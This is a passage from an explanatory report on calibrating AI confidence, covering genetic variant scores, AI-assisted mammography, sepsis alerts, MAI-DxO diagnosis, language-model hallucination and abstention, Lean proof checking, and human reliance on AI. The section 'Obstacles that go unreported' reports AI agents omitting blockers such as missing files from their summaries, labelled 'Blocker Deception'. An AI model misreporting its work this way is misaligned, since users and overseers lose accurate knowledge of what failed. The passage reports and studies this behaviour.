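A variant with a score of 0.75 is labeled "likely pathogenic", but that score counts as no evidence on the clinical scale. Someone who doesn't know this could easily mistake the label for a diagnosis.

Strong scores also occur in patients whose illness has another cause. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* applied calibrated cutoffs for four older programs to patients' variants in disease-associated genes. Each program gave the typical patient one variant with strong evidence of being pathogenic. Among the variants with strong evidence that were already in ClinVar, laboratories had classified 12% to 29% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 7% to 10% as benign or likely benign. The rest were uncertain or disputed. Variants with moderate or strong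 evidence were more common in recessive genes, where a single altered copy usually causes no disease.

### Why one set of cutoffs doesn't suit every gene

The calibrated ranges above come from pooling variants across the genome, because few genes have enough variants with known classifications to be calibrated alone. However, pooling hides differences between genes.

Genes differ in the share of their variants that are pathogenic. Chen and colleagues estimated this share for 648 genes and got values from nearly 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. Four points of evidence would raise a variant's chance of being pathogenic from 5% to about 50%, or from 32.2% to about 90%.

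The meaning of a score can also depend on the gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that AlphaMissense works well in BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, when scores up to 0.65 count as evidence that a variant is benign and scores from 0.75 count as evidence that it is pathogenic. Only 78 of 1,519 variants (5%) fall in between. A BRCA1 variant with a score of 0.60 has the developers' label "likely pathogenic" and gets no points on the genome-wide scale, but on the BRCA1 scale its score counts as evidence that the variant is benign.

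Even the gene's own scale averages over a wide range of scores. Scores up to 0.65, taken as a group, reduced the odds that a variant was pathogenic about 7.5-fold, while scores up to 0.34 reduced them about 24-fold. The evidence against pathogenicity for a variant scoring 0.60 must therefore be weaker than the 7.5-fold average.

Chen and colleagues calibrated AlphaMissense and two other programs, REVEL and MutPred2, for individual genes. They could do this for at least one program in 132 genes. These make up only 3.1% of disease-associated genes, but laboratories test them often, and a typical one has 565 uncertain variants in ClinVar, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene. The clearest gain was for REVEL in MSH2, another cancer gene. The share of variants with known classifications that got evidence in the right direction rose from 53% with genome-wide cutoffs to 93% with MSH2's own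 cutoffs.

AlphaMissense gained less from gene-specific cutoffs, which matched the expected strength of evidence better than the genome-wide cutoffs in 47 of 98 genes, equally well in 17 and worse in 34. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

For genes with too few known variants, Chen and colleagues grouped parts of different proteins in which a program's scores had similar distributions. This makes sense because two parts of one protein can differ more than similar parts of two proteins. In the gene COL12A1, for example, REVEL gives low scores to most variants in one kind of domain and high scores to most in another, so a single pair of cutoffs doesn't suit either kind.

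With REVEL, the grouped cutoffs raised the share of benign variants that got benign evidence by 8.5 percentage points. But they lowered the share of pathogenic variants that got pathogenic evidence by 11.4 points, and raised the share of them that wrongly got benign evidence by 3.2 points. When Chen and colleagues used a gene's own cutoffs where possible and grouped ones elsewhere, AlphaMissense provided evidence for 23.6% more variants and its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.78, but MutPred2's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

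These accuracy figures are partly circular, because laboratories often used computational scores to classify the variants. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at variants that expert panels could classify without such scores. REVEL's grouped cutoffs did better than its genome-wide cutoffs in only 7 of 14 genes. Its gene-specific cutoffs did at least as well as the genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes.

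A second check used health records from a large American research programme. For the gene PTEN, AlphaMissense variants with at least two points of grouped evidence had an odds ratio for disease of 2.2, meaning that carriers had 2.2 times the odds of disease that non-carriers had. The ratio rose to 3.1 for at least three points and 5.3 for at least four. With genome-wide cutoffs, it stayed at about 2.4 at all three thresholds, so more points did not mean higher risk. Results were inconsistent in most other genes. In TSC2, variants with the strongest grouped evidence of being benign had an odds ratio of 2.4, although benign variants should have a ratio of about 1.

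The practical benefit so far is modest. Chen and colleagues replaced the computational evidence in expert panels' variant classifications with their own and recalculated the totals. The combined method reduced the number of uncertain variants by 12.4%. When they tested gene-specific and grouped cutoffs separately, no variant switched between benign and pathogenic.

### One radiologist or two?

Breast screening programmes in Sweden and many other countries have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). This takes a lot of radiologists' time, and nearly all the scans show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could show which scans need the second reading.

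The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists while they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of assigning readers by score from the effect of this help.

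The score ranks scans by risk and is not a percentage. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, including those with low scores, which nobody would check in ordinary selective prediction. The cutoff only decided whether a second radiologist also read the scan, so the first could still catch a cancer that the program had missed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the trial's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI support and 2.0% with standard reading. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

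The later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If standard screening takes two readings per scan, the AI group needed about 1.1.

A screening method can find more cancers without finding the ones that matter most, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was worse than double reading, and it was not. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers in the trial that screening found, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists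 correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Together, these figures imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 1.6 with AI support. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer came to light between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Some would have been found then, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel sees a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this view, but small cancers that have not spread would also be expected from overdiagnosis, so longer follow-up is needed.

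The score itself would have missed many of the interval cancers. In a separate group of Norwegian women, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the earlier screening. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%. A newer version of Transpara gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers.

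Some interval cancers are not visible at the earlier screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists sort the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancer into those that showed no cancer, those with slight signs and those with an overlooked cancer. A program that reads only the scan cannot reliably flag the first group.

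Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a score to add checks instead of removing them. Two radiologists read every scan, and if the program's risk score was above a cutoff, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had marked it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional double reading. Two radiologists still have to read every scan, so the method suits a programme that wants to find more cancers and has enough radiologists.

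### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment lowers the risk of death, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic, an American company that supplies patient-record software, built a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. When the risk passes a cutoff that the hospital chooses, the software can alert a nurse or doctor.

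Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before outsiders published much about its accuracy. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the cutoff they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). About one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

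Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so random scores would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models ranked patients less accurately in outside tests than Epic had reported.

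Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals were expected to be able to adapt using their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The lowest is about as good as the best earlier result for the first version, although the tests covered different hospitals. But the study still found that staff got a great many alerts and that only a small share of them were correct.

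Even a score that ranks patients well can produce mostly false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and an alarm goes off for 40 of them and for 10% of the other 950. There would be 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% would be correct. A stricter cutoff would reduce the false alarms but miss more than the current ten cases.

Repeated scoring increases the risk of false alarms. Many evaluations use only each patient's highest score, so a patient counts as one alarm however often the score passes the cutoff. If each calculation had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 63% of patients without sepsis would have at least one false alarm in 100 calculations. The real figure would be lower because successive scores for the same patient are similar, but a small error rate per calculation can still produce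 many false alarms over a hospital stay.

Sepsis alarms also complicate the rule for choosing a cutoff, which assumes that every check is equally burdensome. A nurse who has answered seven false alarms may respond more slowly to the eighth, so a false alarm can do harm beyond the time spent on it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to find ways to silence alerts. For example, silencing repeated alerts for a patient a doctor has just examined should miss fewer cases than raising the cutoff for everybody.

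### What could a doctor know about the 17%?

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients in simulated cases. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO decides what to ask and which tests to order as it goes along, whereas existing medical models typically receive all the findings at once.

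In the main test, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General doctors were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% with them (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On a second set of cases, from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right in 80% and doctors in 47%. Although 83% is a strong result, the comparison with general doctors somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because specialists would normally handle cases as hard as those in the main test.

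It also leaves about 52 of the 304 diagnoses wrong. A doctor would want to know which ones, just as Curry did with AlphaFold 2.

The system does track its uncertainty. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the study's preprint, describes how one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, ranked by probability, and updates it after each finding. Another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The panel gives its final answer once its certainty passes a threshold.

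But the preprint doesn't report the final probability for each case or test whether the probabilities were calibrated. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an account of the *Science* version, describes the ranked list but doesn't mention a calibration test either. The threshold doesn't help the doctor, because the panel applies it before every final diagnosis, right or wrong. The system can ask for more information, but it can't decline a case and must eventually name a disease.

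Nori and colleagues include a full transcript of one case, a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. MAI-DxO first ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder) above Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare blood disorder) and lymphoma. When a blood test for IgG4 came back normal, Erdheim-Chester moved to the top, and the system ordered a biopsy and X-rays to test for it. The list ranks the three diseases but gives no percentages, so a reader can't tell whether the first was at 90% or 40%.

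Without a score that separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones, a doctor has to treat every diagnosis as having a 17% chance of being wrong. Checking them all is then worthwhile whenever missing an error would be worse than doing about six checks, as it would be for most serious diseases.

The system still often gives the doctor a way to check its leading diagnosis, by naming a test that could confirm it or rule it out. DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. MAI-DxO linked these to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. That result is a much better reason to trust the diagnosis than the system's average accuracy of 83%. For diseases without a decisive test, the doctor would have to rely more on the system's reasoning.

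Disagreement between repeated runs could also warn that a diagnosis may be wrong. In one version of MAI-DxO, several panels work on the same case independently and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues report in their preprint that this raised accuracy to 85.5%. They don't report how often the panels disagreed or whether disagreement predicted errors, though both would be easy to calculate.

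The diagnoses in the 17% are probably not all equally wrong, and some may be partly or even entirely right. A second language model scored each diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and only a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A diagnosis in the right general category but with a major error about the cause or site got a 3. Doctors checked a sample of 112 diagnoses from people and the AI. They disagreed with the second model's scoring on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those.

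Any confidence score fitted to these cases would also need new calibration before hospitals could use it. Every patient in the main set had a serious or puzzling disease, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. When the system ordered a test that the case report didn't mention, another language model, which knew the correct diagnosis, made up a plausible result. In the Erdheim-Chester case, the biopsy result was made up this way. Doctors reviewed 508 of this model's answers and found none that gave the diagnosis away, but real test results are often less clear.

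The simulation also didn't establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. If that study records the system's probabilities before the true diagnosis is known, it would show whether those probabilities can identify the system's errors.

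### Learning when to hand over

Even a well-calibrated probability of error doesn't show whether the doctor would do better. A method called learning to defer tries to account for this by training the system on past cases to decide when to answer and when to pass the patient to a doctor. The decision can then depend on how well the system and the doctor each do with similar cases.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the system's uncertainty to the information used to decide which patients to defer to doctors. They tested the method on hospital discharge summaries, structured patient data and chest X-rays. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for learning to defer without the uncertainty estimate. Both had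 an F1 score of 0.96.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri also compared their method with a simple cutoff on uncertainty. Such a cutoff fails when the system is confidently wrong about many patients, because it doesn't refer them to a doctor. A system that learns from past failures may recognize such cases if they have something in common and the training data include enough of them. It also has to learn how good the doctors are, so a hospital with different specialists might need to retrain it.

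## Can language models tell which of their answers are wrong?

MAI-DxO gets its diagnoses from general-purpose language models, so the lack of warnings on wrong diagnoses is partly a problem with those models. A user can get a confidence estimate from a language model in several ways. These estimates help identify wrong answers, but how much they help depends on the model, the kind of question and even the wording of the request.

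### Why text is harder to score than a protein

AlphaFold could be trained to estimate its errors using measured structures, but text rarely comes with such a standard. If a paragraph made 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were right would be only 36%. A single confidence score for the paragraph wouldn't show which claim to check. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tries scoring each claim separately. In its test of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on trivia questions, the scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

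Graders also disagree about what is correct, even for short factual answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared automatic graders with hand-checked labels for 240 replies. A language-model grader agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, and a text-matching program 83.8%. Some of Moon's conclusions about the models' confidence changed with the choice of grader. Legal advice or a historical explanation would be even harder to grade.

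Training adds to the difficulty, because a language model gets its best score on most tests by guessing whenever it is unsure.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the reply's exact wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives 60% to "Paris", 25% to "It's Paris" and 10% to "The capital is Paris". All three replies are correct and together they have a probability of 95%, but "Paris" alone has only 60%. A common misconception can also have a high probability, because the probability measures how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, not whether the text is true.

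A method called P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The user shows the model its own answer in a new conversation, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token for "yes". The raw values can be far too high. Moon tested small open models under a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only when the answer had more than a 75% chance of being correct. Answering whenever raw P(True) exceeded 75% scored worse than declining every question.

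The overconfidence seems to come largely from the later stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which rewards well-calibrated probabilities for the same reason that AlphaFold's lDDT bins do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage and less so after reinforcement learning. Moon found a similar change in four families of open models, where training on people's preferences between answers raised overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the difference, and the ranking of answers stayed about the same, so preference training had mostly distorted the scale of the confidence estimates.

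Outsiders can't always get a model's token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and the probabilities of the answer options were unavailable for two of them. When developers have token probabilities, these can be useful even without labelled cases. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used them to train six small open models to decline doubtful questions, and detected no difference between this method and training with correctness labels. The test covered only short factual questions in English.

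### Stated percentages

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models how sure they were of their answers to 200 unpublished questions and scored the stated percentages with the Brier score. Two models beat the one human tester, though one person is a weak standard for people in general. Several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly states its chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an accurate model may not give accurate percentages. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer releases were not always better.

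*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that the confidence percentage a model states depends more on how firmly it holds to its answer than on whether the answer is right. However, when the four reasoning models in the study were later given the option of abstaining, they did so more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. This was true of every model on all four datasets.

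Training a model to state better percentages can improve its calibration without making the percentages useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model that had given near-certain confidence for almost every answer. Two of the three trained versions then gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers. That was much closer to the model's real accuracy, so the Brier score improved, but a user could no longer use the percentages to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

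### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing tends to vary. Suppose a user asks a model ten times which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics and gets these replies:

| Reply | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Stockholm" | 4 | Stockholm |
| "Stockholm, Sweden" | 2 | Stockholm |
| "It was Stockholm" | 1 | Stockholm |
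| "Antwerp" | 2 | Antwerp |
| "London" | 1 | London |

Counted by exact wording, the most common reply has only 40% of the total. Counted by meaning, Stockholm has 70%, Antwerp 20% and London 10%. A single number for the spread is the entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is each group's share. It is 0 when all the replies agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. Here it is 1.47 by wording but only 0.80 by meaning, so a count by wording makes the model look much less certain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues used the version based on meaning, semantic entropy, to detect false answers in a 2024 *Nature* paper. A second model usually does the grouping, and it can make mistakes too.

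Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these replies would have looked like a known fact, but the disagreement among them is a clear sign that they were unreliable.

The best figures for leading commercial models come from a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores.

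| Model | Right / wrong / no answer, alone | With agreement check | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 55% → 63% |

For the first three models, the check caught about two-thirds of the errors but also withheld 14% to 27% of the right answers. It caught only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, perhaps because that model had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. Most of the remaining errors are repeated ones, which agreement between answers can't reveal, as with AlphaFold 3's ten closed models of cereblon.

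These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The check requires three model calls per question. Like ipTM, the share of replies that agree must be recalibrated before it can be used as a probability.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also train a second model to predict from the first model's activations whether an answer is right, much as AlphaFold's confidence network predicts lDDT. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 by adding an output that estimates whether a language model knows the answer to a question. Moon cites later work in which Orgad and colleagues found that activations carried extra information about errors.

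This method needs only one answer per question, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial models don't have. A detector trained on trivia questions may also fail on questions about tax law.

### Why guessing pays

A hallucination is a plausible false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues argue in both papers that training makes some hallucinations likely and that the usual tests reward them.

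The first part concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a calibrated model that has had only its first stage of training will give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. Such a model imitates text that states birthdays, and it can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead.

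The second part explains why that training may not be enough. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering scores higher whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, an honest "I don't know" could still score below a helpful answer with factual errors.

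Scoring models only on accuracy can favor one that makes many more errors. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, but o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, nearly four times GPT-5-mini's 20.8%. GPT-5-mini declined to answer the remaining questions.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is to take away L points for each wrong answer and to tell the model so in the question. Answering then earns

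p − (1 − p) × L

on average. This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

This is the same calculation as the earlier rule for deciding when to show a doubtful prediction, with a right answer worth one point.

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
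|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but this is a slip. The 2026 version has the correct figure of 3.)

With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions on the SimpleQA results above, and GPT-5-mini would score −5. Telling a cautious model the scoring rule also lets it guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. When told there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

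The agreement check lowered the accuracy of all four models under ordinary scoring, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject it. But it improved every model's score under the stated rules at every penalty tested, so scoring with a penalty could give developers a reason to adopt it.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores reward the wrong design, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, although most tests still gave no credit for abstaining. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions without being told of any penalty, so its developers must have been aiming for something besides accuracy.

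They also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that behaves well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when a patient asks about a drug dose without mentioning a penalty. Scoring every reply as right, wrong or abstaining also has no category for a useful hedge such as "probably 1912", or for an essay with one error.

### Whether models follow the threshold

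A scoring rule can reward good judgement, but the model still needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and has to apply the rule to that estimate. The four commercial models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the agreement check, all of them scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by declining every question.

In November 2026 Moon found a more basic failure in small open models. The main test used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. An added line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the suggestion of abstaining and not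 to the number.

Moon then used a program outside the model to decide whether to give the model's answer. The program recalibrated P(True) by isotonic regression on questions with known answers, and gave the answer only if the recalibrated value exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Of those, right | Answered with the outside cutoff | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
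| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside cutoff follows the threshold much better, and at 50% it lets through over six times as many answers. However, its labels came from the same collection of questions. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, the cutoff at 75% did worse than declining every question. The same problem, distribution shift, affected the recalibrated ipTM scores.

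Training the threshold into the model had mixed results. One version of OLMo 3 learned to decline about 99% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but answered 93% or more of them when the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words." A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence undid its tendency to decline too. Qwen2.5 7B did better. At a threshold not used in its training, it outscored the policy of always abstaining. Moon tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

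The public figure for one of those stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is an average hallucination rate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave this rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. Either figure for Astra would be a large improvement, but the edit changed Sol's reported rate from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

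### Obstacles that go unreported

When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task with files and software, the user needs to hear about anything that went wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

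This differs from overconfidence about a birthday because software normally returns an error message when a file is missing, and the model can report that error without estimating any probability. Better calibration would therefore help little in such cases. A simpler safeguard is a separate program that shows the user every failed step in the agent's log, even if the agent's own summary omits them.

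### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an outside check can replace the model's own confidence estimate. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

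Most such code uses Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, users can also export a proof and check it with independent software. The author's reliability doesn't matter. If an AI system produces 99 faulty proofs and one sound one, the kernel rejects the 99. A proof that relies on a wrong sign fails at the step where the sign matters.

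The check certifies that the formal statement is true, given the axioms and definitions in the code, but not that it matches what the mathematicians meant. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean, finds a proof, and has a separate checker verify each step. The checker wouldn't catch an error in the translation. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless formula can be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. If the translation includes contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

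A Lean certificate shows that a paper's proof of its formal statement is correct, but the lack of one doesn't show that the paper is wrong. About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts had no certificate. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, but they include only errors found within a day, so they are weak evidence about the rest. OpenAI had supplied a certificate with every result in an earlier set of ten, in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Checking hundreds of papers by hand is slow, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the limits of personal checking as a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics even without AI.

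Few other subjects have checks as strong. Programmers can prove that software meets a formal specification, but they more often run tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of. A database search can confirm that a cited article exists, but not that it supports the claim. Web search helps models answer more questions correctly, but Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scores still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

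A protein structure can be checked by experiment and a diagnosis by a medical test, but these take time and may be inconclusive. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. No procedure settles whether a legal argument, a historical interpretation or advice on a hard decision is right, and experts may disagree about whether it contains an error.

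## Do people make better decisions when they see confidence estimates?

When no outside check is available, users have to judge how far to trust an output, and a confidence estimate should help. Experiments have measured whether people rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, and whether the person and the system together make fewer errors. People can get better at judging when to rely on the system without the two together making fewer errors.

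Suppose an AI system is confident in half of its predictions, and is right on 95% of those and 55% of the rest, or 75% overall. A person who is right 70% of the time in both groups can follow the system when it is confident, use their own judgement otherwise, and reach 82.5%. A second person is right on 75% of the cases where the system is confident and 50% of the others. The system is more accurate than this person in both groups, so they can't do better than the 75% they would get by always following it, however well they read the confidence scores.

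### Better reliance without better decisions

In the main experiment of *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers used census data to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, they could keep their own answer or switch to an AI model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

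Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, so the display changed their reliance in the right direction. But their final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and the model did better at every level of confidence because cases that were hard for it were hard for people too. The researchers gave half the participants a model that ignored marital status, so these people had information the model lacked, but this made no significant difference. With only nine people in each version of the experiment, though, a modest gain could have gone undetected.

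People can also rely on a system too little. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their initial answer cut the odds that they would adopt a contradictory AI answer by about 42%.

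### Radiologists and AI probabilities

Professionals should have more knowledge of their own to contribute. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI program's probability for each possible finding, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

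The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the program's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the program never saw, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the program's probability for a finding made the radiologists more accurate when it was below 20% and less accurate when it was in the middle range. Perfect reasoners would not become less accurate this way, because they would ignore an uninformative number.

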